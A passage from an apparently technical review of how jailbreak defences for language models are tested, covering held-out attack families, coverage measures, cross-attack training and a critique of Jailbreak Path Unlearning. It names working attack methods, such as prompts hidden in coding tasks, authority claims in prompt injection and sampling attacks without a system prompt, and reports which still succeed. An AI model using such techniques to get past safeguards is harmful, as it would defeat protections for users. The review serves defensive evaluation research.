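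Prediction failed most clearly when Che and colleagues changed the task as well as the attack. The models' scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP scores. After Che and colleagues accounted for this, the amount of WMDP knowledge that tampering recovered predicted little about scores on the institute's evaluation. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text were again partial exceptions. Tampering can therefore give some warning about new prompts for the same questions, but that warning may not carry over to a different test of dangerous ability.

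### A test that would support the claim

To claim that a defence works on held-out attacks, a developer should leave whole families of attacks out of training. Leaving out individual prompts isn't enough, because a model trained on 90 role-play templates has probably learned most of what it needs to resist the next ten. With five families, that means training five versions of the model, each without one family, and attacking each version with the family left out of its training. The test questions should also be new.

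*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this design to test a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. But the attacks in all four families had the same goal, which may have made them easier to recognise. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which were tested on a more varied collection of jailbreaks, did far worse on the methods left out of training. Because the test is harder when the families differ more, the developer should decide how to group the attacks before seeing any results, and publish the grouping.

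Safe Unlearning uses no jailbreaks in training, so every attack family is held out. But an attack is no longer held out if a developer uses it to choose settings, for example by trying ten values of $\beta$ and keeping the one that does best against PAIR.

Each attack family and a baseline of plain questions should get the same number of attempts, to separate the effect of the attack from that of asking repeatedly. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each family and each model. Leaving out a known family only imitates the arrival of an unknown one, so the developer also needs an adaptive test to draw any conclusions about determined attackers.

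Results should include the success rate for the attack family with the highest rate as well as the mean. They should also include over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. Zhang and colleagues' figures for three defences on Mistral-7B, in per cent and with over-refusal measured on XSTest, show why all three numbers are necessary.

| Defence | Mean ASR | Worst ASR | Over-refusal |
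|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 4.4 | 25 | 24.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 5.9 | 19 | 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 6.3 | 26 | 7.2 |

Each defence does best in one column. With only 100 questions per attack, the differences in ASR could easily be due to chance. The difference in over-refusal is much less likely to be, since DPO refused 61 of 250 requests and Safe Unlearning refused 18.

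## How can the coverage of attack paths be measured?

A tester can measure what share of a known set of attacks a test covers, but nobody has a complete set. Existing measures count the internal states that prompts reach, or the techniques that succeed. Training a model on attacks from one method and then testing it on attacks from another comes closest to measuring generalisation.

The idea of coverage comes from software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. Low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't find a bug in a line they never run. But even high coverage is only weak reassurance, since a line that works in every test can still fail on other inputs. For example, a division can work for every number in the tests and still fail on zero.

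### Counting active neurons

Researchers first carried the idea over to neural networks by treating neurons, the units that each output a number, like lines of code. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general definition:

$$\text{coverage}(f, D) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\varphi\big(f(u, D)\big)$$

$U$ is a set of units in the network $f$, $f(u, D)$ is the set of values that unit $u$ takes on the test set $D$, and $\varphi$ turns those values into a score. In the simplest version, neuron coverage, each unit is one neuron, and $\varphi$ is 1 if any of the neuron's values exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If 600 of 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold on at least one prompt, coverage is 60%.

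In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether coverage changes with jailbreaks on four open models of 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary requests, then again after adding 500 paraphrases of those requests, 500 plain harmful requests or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by 3.16% on average, the harmful requests by about 6.2%, and the jailbreak prompts by 15.23%.

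Jailbreaks therefore activated neurons that ordinary requests had not, but this may have little to do with safety. Two of the models had no safety training, yet one of them, Pythia-12B, showed the largest rise, at 24%. Much of the effect may come from the jailbreaks' unusual wording, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for these two models. Harmless requests in the same templates would have tested this, but the study didn't include any.

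Ren and colleagues did control for unusual text, though on ordinary language tasks such as classifying news, judging sentiment and translating. They made small changes to the inputs, such as misspelling a word. Some changes caused the model to give a wrong answer, and those that didn't served as noise. Both kinds usually raised coverage, but the inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more than the noise (the paper's results section has 0.28%). Coverage was responding mainly to new text, whether or not it caused an error.

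Coverage was better at tracking simple diversity. It reflected how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were divided among categories in 30. The 0.32% figure may not apply to jailbreaks, because none of these tasks involved them and a misspelling that changes a news label is a much smaller failure than a page of dangerous instructions. But it does show that extra coverage can't count as a sign of danger without a noise control.

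### Measuring only the directions related to harm

Most neurons have little to do with harm. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage along a small number of directions that they derive from harmful prompts. RACC stands for representation-aware coverage criteria. The method needs white-box access and has five steps:

1. The tester picks about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm that the test should cover. These are the calibration prompts.
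2. The tester runs them through the model, records the hidden state $h(x)$ of each prompt at a middle layer, and computes the average $\mu$.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which these hidden states vary most. RACC keeps the top 64 of them, $v_1$ to $v_{64}$.
4. For each prompt $x$ in the test set, the tester computes its activation along each direction, $f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}(h(x) - \mu)$. This is how far the prompt's hidden state lies from the average in that direction.
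5. Six criteria turn the activations into coverage scores.

| Criterion | What it gives the share of |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the $k$ strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Levels of activation that the prompts reach, over all directions |
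| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters of calibration prompts to which at least one test prompt falls closest |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt unusually far from the centre |

Wei, Zhang and colleagues designed the criteria so that coverage should barely rise when a tester adds paraphrases or harmless prompts, but rise clearly when the tester adds successful jailbreaks.

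Take again the developer who bans instructions for paper animals. Suppose that the model's hidden states consist of three neurons and that $\mu = (1, 1, 1)$. PCA has kept two directions, $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, which is strong for birds, and $v_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, which is strong for mammals. A direction counts as covered above 1, and a neuron counts as active above 2. The tester adds four prompts one at a time:

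| Prompt | $h(x)$ | $(f_1, f_2)$ | Directions covered so far | Neurons covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to fold a crane | (4, 1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| The same question, reworded | (3.8, 1.2, 1) | (2.8, 0.2) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| A question about the weather | (1.3, 0.9, 7) | (0.3, −0.1) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A role-play about folding a creature that is half crane, half fox | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

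The weather question raises neuron coverage because it activates the third neuron. It doesn't raise RACC's score because neither direction includes that neuron. The role-play activates both directions at once, so it also raises pairwise coverage from 0 to 1. But a role-play that asked only for the crane might be close to the first prompt and add no coverage, even if it got an answer that the plain question didn't.

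In the main experiment, Wei, Zhang and colleagues started with plain harmful prompts from one of two benchmarks, SorryBench or ORBench, and added the same number of prompts of each kind. The table shows the average rise in coverage, in per cent, across three models with 7 billion parameters. The RACC columns show the average for RACC's six criteria, and the neuron columns show the average for five older measures.

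| Prompts added | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neurons | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

RACC is clearly less affected by harmless prompts, which raised the older measures more than anything else did. This makes it useful for cleaning up a test set. In one test, half the prompts in a SorryBench pool were paraphrases or harmless. Halfway through the selection, 75% of the prompts chosen using three of RACC's criteria were useful, compared with 25% for the older measures, which is worse than choosing at random.

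The evidence that RACC responds to jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, adding jailbreaks increased coverage only slightly more than adding more plain harmful prompts. When the researchers varied the settings on one model, jailbreaks added more coverage than plain harmful prompts in only 4 of 36 cases, although the paper's text says jailbreaks had a consistent advantage.

The likely reason is that RACC's directions mostly represent kinds of harm. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts that most strongly activated five of the directions, they found themes such as deception, weapons and self-harm. Coverage also rose by 52% when they replaced 100 prompts from two categories of harm with 100 prompts from ten. RACC is therefore better evidence of which harms a test set covers than of which attack techniques it covers. Unlike Wang and colleagues' measure of path overlap, it also records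 only where a hidden state ends up, not which units produced it.

A tester could calibrate on jailbreaks from many families instead of benchmark questions. Ball and colleagues found that part of each jailbreak's effect on the hidden state is specific to that jailbreak, so some of the resulting directions might represent techniques. The formula would also need fixing, because it counts only activations above a positive threshold. It therefore gives a direction and its opposite different scores, although which of the two PCA returns is arbitrary. Taking the absolute value of each activation would solve this.

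### Counting the techniques that work

A tester can also take a list of attack techniques and calculate the share that have succeeded at least once. This requires no access to the model's internals.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) does this for prompt injection (hidden instructions) in AI agents. Prompt injection is a different threat from a chat jailbreak, but the same measure would work for both. The paper lists 34 techniques in six classes. Its attacker, AutoPI, has one version that tries the listed techniques in turn and another that keeps refining a single proven attack. The paper compares both versions with other attackers, including CtH, which uses reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies. The table shows results against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

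| Attacker | ASR | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying each technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

CtH succeeded about twice as often as the broad version of AutoPI but used far fewer techniques. An attacker rewarded for success has no reason to stop using a technique that works, and over 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. In the extreme case, a single technique that worked in 84 of 100 scenarios would give an ASR of 84% and a coverage of 1 in 34. A developer who blocked that technique might think the problem was solved, even though the other 33 were still untested.

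A test with gaps can only make a model look safer than it is. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attack from class $c$. If $C$ is the set of all classes and $S$ the classes in the test, then

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class of attack against which the model is weakest. Even a clever attacker who can use any technique may not find that class. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one type of injection.

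AutoPI leads in coverage partly because it draws its attacks from the same list used to score them. Its lead shrinks in a fairer comparison that uses 98 successes from each attacker. In that comparison, AutoPI's broad version covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH.

Counting only successful techniques also confuses the attack's breadth with the model's weakness. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much more resistant, the broad version of AutoPI succeeded with only nine techniques. The test was no narrower, because AutoPI still worked through the list in the scenarios where nothing succeeded. A developer who wants to know what a test covered should therefore ask which techniques the tester tried, and use the successes to see which ones still work.

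### Training on one attack and testing on another

Two attacks may have different names, or activate different neurons, and still stop working after the same training. The cross-attack test checks for this directly. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse prompts generated by one attack method, then attacked it with each of the methods in turn.

The paper's own method, S-GFN, builds on generative flow networks (GFN). A GFN attacker learns to write each attack prompt $y$ with a probability $\pi(y)$ proportional to $R(y)$, the average harmfulness of the replies it draws. This should produce many different attacks, whereas an attacker that seeks only the highest score tends to repeat one. Ordinary GFN training has to estimate the sum of $R$ over all possible prompts, which makes it unstable. S-GFN avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs:

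$$\mathcal{L}(y_1, y_2) = \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

The sum would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels out in the ratio.

The other two main methods were Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and Rainbow Teaming, which fills in a grid of topics and styles. The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each row of the table is an attack, and the last four columns show its ASR, in per cent, after the target was trained on the attacks named at the top of each column. "Distinct" is the number of groups with different meanings among the attack's prompts, out of 1,024, that succeeded on the original model.

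| Attack | Distinct | Original model | GFN | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | S-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 18 | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| S-GFN | 134 | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

Training a model on one method's attacks cut that method's success rate to below 5% in every case, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have thought all four defences worked. But the defences differed on attacks that weren't used in training. The model trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks still gave harmful answers to 83% of S-GFN's prompts.

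Attacks from GFN and S-GFN succeeded almost equally often against the original model. But a model trained on GFN's attacks still failed on 22.53% of S-GFN's, while one trained on S-GFN's attacks failed on only 0.03% of GFN's. S-GFN's attacks therefore seem to cover most of what GFN's do, but not the other way round.

The number of distinct attacks doesn't fully explain these results. GFN produced the fewest, yet training on its attacks protected better against S-GFN than training on attacks from Jailbreak-R1 or Rainbow Teaming, possibly because GFN and S-GFN train in similar ways and so produce related attacks. If so, S-GFN is not a fully held-out attack for a model trained on GFN's attacks.

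Low rates in the table can also be misleading, because a weak attack has a low ASR even when training has barely affected it. Training on GFN's attacks reduced Jailbreak-R1's ASR from 7.36% to 2.96%, so it kept about 40% of its original ASR, compared with 24% for S-GFN. A tester should report this share alongside the ASR.

This test comes closest to measuring generalisation because it uses attacks that were absent from the model's training. RACC and technique counts give only indirect evidence of generalisation. But Kwon and colleagues trained the model to refuse, so their results don't show how unlearning would transfer. Researchers could test unlearning in the same way by having the model unlearn the answers elicited by one attack method, then attacking it with the others. They would also need to measure over-refusal.

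### Coverage, diversity and realism

A tester with a fixed budget can't maximise everything at once. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured the trade-offs for an attacker model that writes its own harmful requests from short descriptions of 14 kinds of forbidden content, called policies. They used three measures besides the ASR:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed, after removing near-duplicates.
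- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy.
- Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble those of real users.

Fidelity uses a small language model trained on real users' prompts. If $\text{PPL}_D$ is that model's perplexity on real prompts and $\text{PPL}_p$ its perplexity on the attacker's prompts for policy $p$, then over $P$ policies

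$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_D}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

A score of 0.5 would mean that the attacker's prompts are roughly twice as surprising as real ones. The table shows how different ways of training the attacker changed the results against Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attacker's training | Policies covered | Mean ASR | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
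| For success only | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| For success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| For success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| For all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone gave the highest ASR but made the prompts less varied and less realistic than the untrained attacker's. Training for success, variety and realism together improved on the untrained attacker in every column, though ASR was about eight points lower than with training for success alone. That reduction seems acceptable in exchange for a broader test.

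The right balance depends on the threat. Fidelity matters to a developer who wants to estimate how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, but it matters much less when the concern is a determined attacker, who can send prompts that no ordinary user would write. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritising coverage when looking for risks and diversity when collecting training data.

The coverage score is crude, because a policy with an attack success rate of 9% counts as uncovered and one with 11% counts as fully covered. Like RACC, it also counts kinds of harm rather than attack techniques, so an attacker could cover all 14 policies with a single technique.

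### Attacks outside the defined space

All these measures depend on someone deciding in advance what there is to cover. RACC's results depend on the choice of calibration prompts. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on two categories of harm and tested on two others, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched, although the test prompts were just as harmful. Technique coverage depends on which techniques are listed, and Damianakis and Psounis excluded optimised suffixes from their attacker's scope. The cross-attack test can include only attacks that already exist.

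Some jailbreaks fall outside a measure altogether. A measure based on the hidden states of prompts would give the same score with or without an attack that changes only the sampling settings. A new kind of prompt could also change the hidden state mainly in directions that RACC ignores, much as the weather question did in the example. A tester could watch for this by measuring how much of each hidden state lies outside the chosen directions:

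$$\|h(x) - \mu\|^2 - \sum_{j} f_j(x)^2$$

A large value would show that the prompt is unlike the calibration prompts, but not whether it is dangerous, since the weather question would also score highly.

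## Does training on attacks mined from the current model work better than a fixed set?

Training on attacks mined from the current model has worked better than training on a fixed set in the direct comparisons so far, mainly against the kinds of attack included in the training. There is less evidence about other kinds, and it is mixed. Much of it comes from Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU), which repeatedly finds jailbreaks that still work on the model and trains on them. Wang and colleagues released it in January 2026 and published it in July at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Nobody else seems to have replicated it or published a critique yet.

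### How JPU works

JPU starts from the diagnosis that jailbreaks get around unlearning through units it left alone. Wang and colleagues write the goal as a contest:

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(\Phi(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_u(D_r)$$

Here $\pi$ is an attacker's strategy for writing jailbreak prompts $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the path a prompt takes through the network. The loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is high when the path leads to a harmful answer, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss on the retain set $D_r$. The attacker looks for the strategy that maximises the first term, and the defender adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep that maximum low.

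Solving this exactly would mean finding the best possible attack after every update. JPU approximates it with a loop:

1. It samples prompts from a buffer that starts with about 200 jailbreaks, and measures how likely the current model is to answer each one with a stock refusal.
2. It keeps a prompt if the refusal loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is above 0.5. It discards the others, because the model already refuses them.
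3. It varies the harmful questions inside the surviving prompts, trains on the old and new versions together, and adds new prompts that work to the buffer.
4. It scores the units in the MLP layers by how much they contribute to the word "Sure", a common opening for a harmful reply.
5. It subtracts each unit's score on harmless tasks and selects the top 5%. (The paper gives the setting as 0.05, which probably means 5%, although one chart labels it as a percentage.)
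6. It updates the selected part of the network towards refusal.

The score in step 4, for unit $i$ in layer $l$, is

$$\text{Flow}^{(l,i)} = |W^{(l,i)}| \cdot |A^{(l,i)} \odot \nabla A^{(l,i)}|$$

where $W$ is the unit's weight, $A$ is its activation, and $\nabla A$ is how fast the model's score for "Sure" changes with that activation. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2, an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1. It scores 0.6 on jailbreaks, but if it also scores 0.5 on harmless tasks, the difference is only 0.1. A unit that scores 0.4 on jailbreaks and 0.05 on harmless tasks has a difference of 0.35, so JPU would select it first. The absolute values discard the sign, so a unit that works against "Sure" can score as high as one that promotes it.

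The loss in step 6 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in B_t}\big[\mathcal{L}_h(x) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_s(H_{\text{curr}}, H_{\text{safe}})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_u(x)\big]$$

$B_t$ is the current batch of attacks. $\mathcal{L}_h$ trains the model to give a standard refusal, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ pulls its hidden state $H_{\text{curr}}$ towards $H_{\text{safe}}$, the average hidden state of a set of safe examples. Wang and colleagues set $\beta = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$. The first two terms change only the selected 5%, while the last term can change any weight.

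The simulated attacker is fairly weak. It makes random changes to questions and keeps the ones that work, but it doesn't search for the worst possible prompt or produce new techniques. The refusal loss also only approximates attack success, since a model that refuses in unusual words would still have a high loss.

Despite its name, JPU is closer to refusal training on jailbreak prompts, with limits on which weights may change, than to unlearning. None of its loss terms lowers the probability of a harmful answer. Its results are therefore better evidence about the value of renewed attack data than about unlearning.

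### Results on MIX-JAIL

The main test, MIX-JAIL, contains about 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six attack families. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent. RSFT is refusal training on a fixed set of successful jailbreaks, and CKU is Constrained Knowledge Unlearning.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.15 | 16.43 |
| RSFT | 15.20 | 15.10 |
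| Eraser | 14.76 | 15.90 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45 | 15.65 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15 | 14.80 |
| CKU | 8.15 | 14.10 |
| JPU | 4.44 | 12.20 |

JPU did best on both models, but it stopped about four fifths of the successful attacks on Llama-2 and only about a quarter of those on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues ran their ablations only on Llama-2, so the ablations don't show why JPU was so much less effective on Llama-3.

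The remaining ASRs still leave many working prompts, because MIX-JAIL has roughly 1,400 prompts for each of its 50 questions. An ASR of 4.44% leaves an average of about 62 per question, and 12.20% leaves about 170, though the working prompts may be concentrated on a few questions.

The scoring method probably favours JPU over the other defences. Wang and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' CKU paper in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. JPU trains the model to produce such phrases, while circuit breakers often produce nonsense, which this method would count as a harmful answer. The scoring might also help to explain why Safe Unlearning barely helped Llama-3 here. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment with it on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, where a trained classifier judged the replies, PAIR was the only attack to succeed more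 than 4% of the time. The scoring matters less for comparing JPU with and without renewal, because both versions learn the same refusals.

JPU achieved its low rates without refusing everything. On the harmless requests in XSTest, it reduced over-refusal from 28.8% to 22.4% on Llama-2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% on Llama-3. The other defences ranged from 25.6% to 36.4% on Llama-2 and from 5.1% to 6.0% on Llama-3. JPU's improvement on Llama-3 is four requests out of 250. The other defences' rates may not be directly comparable, because most of them don't correspond to a whole number of requests. CKU's 25.56%, for example, would be 63.9 requests. Averaging over several runs could explain this.

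General ability hardly changed. The largest loss was on MT-Bench, where Llama-3 fell from 8.10 to 7.98 out of 10. None of these tests included harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, where a model trained to refuse those templates would be most likely to refuse too much.

### What the test shares with the training data

Five of the six attack families in MIX-JAIL also supplied prompts for JPU's training buffer.

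| Attack family | Technique | Templates or suffixes in MIX-JAIL | In the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | A model generates suffixes like GCG's | 488 | Yes |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates existing templates | 481 | Yes |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites requests and nests them in tasks | 475 | Yes |
| JailBroken | A set of published prompts | 24 | No |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | An AI agent works out attack strategies | 9 | Yes |
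| CodeChameleon | Hides requests in coding tasks | 4 | Yes |

The questions overlap too. MIX-JAIL combines each of its 1,481 templates and suffixes with the 50 harmful questions in AdvB-Short. The questions in JPU's buffer come from the same set, although the buffer may include only some of them.

The published version of the paper adds the claim that there is "no overlap with the evaluation data", because the test uses full jailbreak prompts rather than questions alone. Different templates can make the text of every test prompt new, but putting a familiar question in a new template from a familiar attack family does not test whether unlearning generalises to new attacks or new questions. The baselines, CKU and Safe Unlearning, were at a disadvantage because they trained on harmful questions without jailbreaks, so all six attack families were new to them.

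The overall success rate also hides differences between attack families. AmpleGCG, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM make up 97.5% of the templates and suffixes in the mixture. CodeChameleon and AutoDAN-Turbo, which succeeded against undefended Llama-2 about 65% of the time, make up less than 1%. Most of the attacks that still succeed after JPU probably come from ReNeLLM. In the layer ablation, ReNeLLM succeeded 12.5% of the time against the full version of JPU. Given its share of the mixture, that would account for about 4 percentage points of the remaining 4.44% success rate. JPU therefore seems to be vulnerable to rewritten requests, as Safe Unlearning was when tested with PAIR, even though JPU's training data included ReNeLLM.

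JailBroken, the only attack family in MIX-JAIL that JPU never trained on, succeeded 3.2% of the time against the JPU-trained model. This looks like transfer, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often JailBroken succeeded against the undefended model, so we can't tell how much JPU lowered the rate. That rate also depended heavily on which layers JPU could change.

### Fixed and renewed buffers

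Wang and colleagues tested the effect of renewing the buffer by training a version of JPU that kept its original buffer throughout. Its attack success rate on MIX-JAIL was 7.9%, compared with 4.4% for the full method and 21.15% with no defence. Renewal therefore cut the success rate by nearly half relative to the fixed buffer, but training with the fixed buffer accounted for most of the total reduction.

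They repeated the comparison with increasingly varied buffers. The smallest held only code-based attacks, the next added GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo, and the largest also added suffixes. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2, in per cent.

| Buffer | Test attack | Family in buffer | No defence | Fixed | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | CodeChameleon | Yes | 66.0 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
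| Code only | AutoDAN-Turbo | No | 63.7 | 33.1 | 30.0 |
| Code only | GPTFuzzer | No | 16.4 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| Code and mutation | CodeChameleon | Yes | 66.0 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Code and mutation | AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes | 63.7 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| Code and mutation | GPTFuzzer | Yes | 16.4 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| All three types | CodeChameleon | Yes | 66.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| All three types | AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes | 63.7 | 21.5 | 12.7 |
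| All three types | GPTFuzzer | Yes | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

Renewal worked better than the fixed set in all nine comparisons. The two rows where the test family was missing from the buffer are the most informative, but they suggest different conclusions.

Training on a fixed set of code-based attacks barely helped against GPTFuzzer, while training on a renewed set stopped it almost completely. This is the paper's best evidence that renewal helps with unfamiliar families. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, the fixed set halved the ASR, and renewal lowered it by only another three points, to 30%. That difference could easily be chance, because the figure is based on nine templates. The ASR fell to 17.1% only after the buffer included attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo's own family. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack can't know which of these two cases it will resemble.

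The experiment also changes several things at once, any of which could explain the renewed version's advantage. The renewed version drops prompts that the model already refuses, concentrates on the ones that work and creates new variants, so it trains on many more distinct prompts. A fairer control would save every prompt from a renewed run and train a fresh model on that larger collection, in random order. If the fresh model did equally well, the advantage would come from having more data, regardless of when the model saw each prompt.

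Wang and colleagues conclude that enlarging a fixed dataset isn't enough. But their largest fixed buffer started from only about 200 prompts, and adding more was still helping. AutoDAN-Turbo's attack success rate fell from 33.1% to 28.4% to 21.5% as the buffer grew, without any renewal. They didn't try a fixed set of 20,000 prompts, which might do much better.

### Does it matter which weights JPU changes?

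In the component tests, the choice of weights mattered more than renewing the attacks. When Wang and colleagues selected the same number of weights at random, the ASR on MIX-JAIL was 20.0%, barely below the undefended model's. Replacing the path score with a simpler importance score gave an ASR of 7.7%. Removing the term that pulls hidden states towards safe examples raised the ASR only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.9%.

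They take the poor result with random selection as confirmation that JPU finds the right paths. But the path score is higher for units whose activity strongly affects whether the reply begins with "Sure", so a training step on those units may simply change the model's behaviour more than a step of the same size elsewhere. Random selection might have worked as well with more steps or a higher learning rate. When Li and colleagues froze weights at random in CKU, safety fell only slightly, although they left 20% of the weights in each layer free to change.

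*LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a test for methods that locate knowledge in a network, gives another reason for doubt. It cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the success of unlearning doesn't causally depend on targeting the parameters these methods identify. It also warns against checking one attribution method against another, because agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. The warning applies to JPU's structural evidence. Wang and colleagues report that the paths of jailbreaks and plain harmful questions overlap less after training, but they traced those paths with a score closely related to the one that had selected the weights.

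### Attacks outside the buffer

JPU's other tests used attacks that weren't in its buffer, so they are better evidence of transfer than MIX-JAIL is. AIM is a single role-play template, and the sampling attack changes only the model's sampling settings. AutoDAN, which ran for 20 steps per question, is a different method from AutoDAN-Turbo. ASRs are in per cent.

| Attack and question set | Llama-2, none | CKU | JPU | Llama-3, none | CKU | JPU |
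|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, AdvExtent | 10.79 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 9.83 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 19.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 17.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| AutoDAN, AdvBench | 20.77 | 6.54 | 3.46 | 18.65 | 5.96 | 5.77 |
| AutoDAN, AdvExtent | 27.10 | 12.71 | 11.59 | 24.46 | 9.83 | 11.15 |

The sampling result on Llama-2 is the clearest success. JPU used only altered prompts in training, yet it protected the model against an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged, and on a different set of questions. However, Li and colleagues ran the same attack with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Without one, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on undefended Llama-2 and 71% after CKU. Wang and colleagues report results for only one condition, and their baseline figures match the easier one, with the system prompt. JPU was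 therefore apparently not tested in the harder condition, even though anyone who downloads a model can leave the system prompt out.

AIM also failed almost completely, which counts in JPU's favour, but CKU had already stopped nearly all of it without seeing any jailbreaks. Some of the mutated templates in JPU's buffer may have resembled AIM anyway. (The 0.01% for Llama-2 must be a slip or an unusual count, because Lu and colleagues built AdvExtent with 417 questions, and one success would be 0.24%.)

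AutoDAN is the hardest of these tests because it adjusts its prompt to the defended model. On Llama-3 with AdvExtent, JPU did slightly worse than both CKU and Safe Unlearning, which scored 10.79%. The gap between JPU and CKU is about five or six questions, too few to show that JPU is worse. JPU's lead over CKU on Llama-2 is about as small, so it doesn't show that JPU is better either. Against AutoDAN, the closest thing here to an unfamiliar, adaptive attack, training on mined jailbreaks gave no clear advantage over unlearning plain harmful answers.

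The evidence for JPU is stronger on new questions. It took its training questions from a set of 50, while CKU trained on all 520 questions in AdvBench. JPU still had a lower ASR on AdvBench under every attack in both models, except for one tie at zero. On Llama-2, for instance, three fixed GCG suffixes worked on 11.54% of AdvBench questions before any defence, 4.23% after CKU and 0.58% after JPU. JPU's buffer included suffixes, but at least 470 of the 520 questions were not in it.

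### Fixed and renewed training in other defences

Other studies suggest that both kinds of training transfer best to attacks that resemble those in the training data. Lu and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with AIM, GCG and AutoDAN, then trained it to refuse a fixed set of all the prompts that had worked (RSFT in the first table). The success rate of persuasion attacks, which were not in the set, fell from 67.30% to 13.65% on AdvBench questions. This is substantial transfer, although Eraser, which used no jailbreaks, lowered the rate further, to 8.84%. RSFT also reduced MMLU accuracy from 47.0% to 42.4%.

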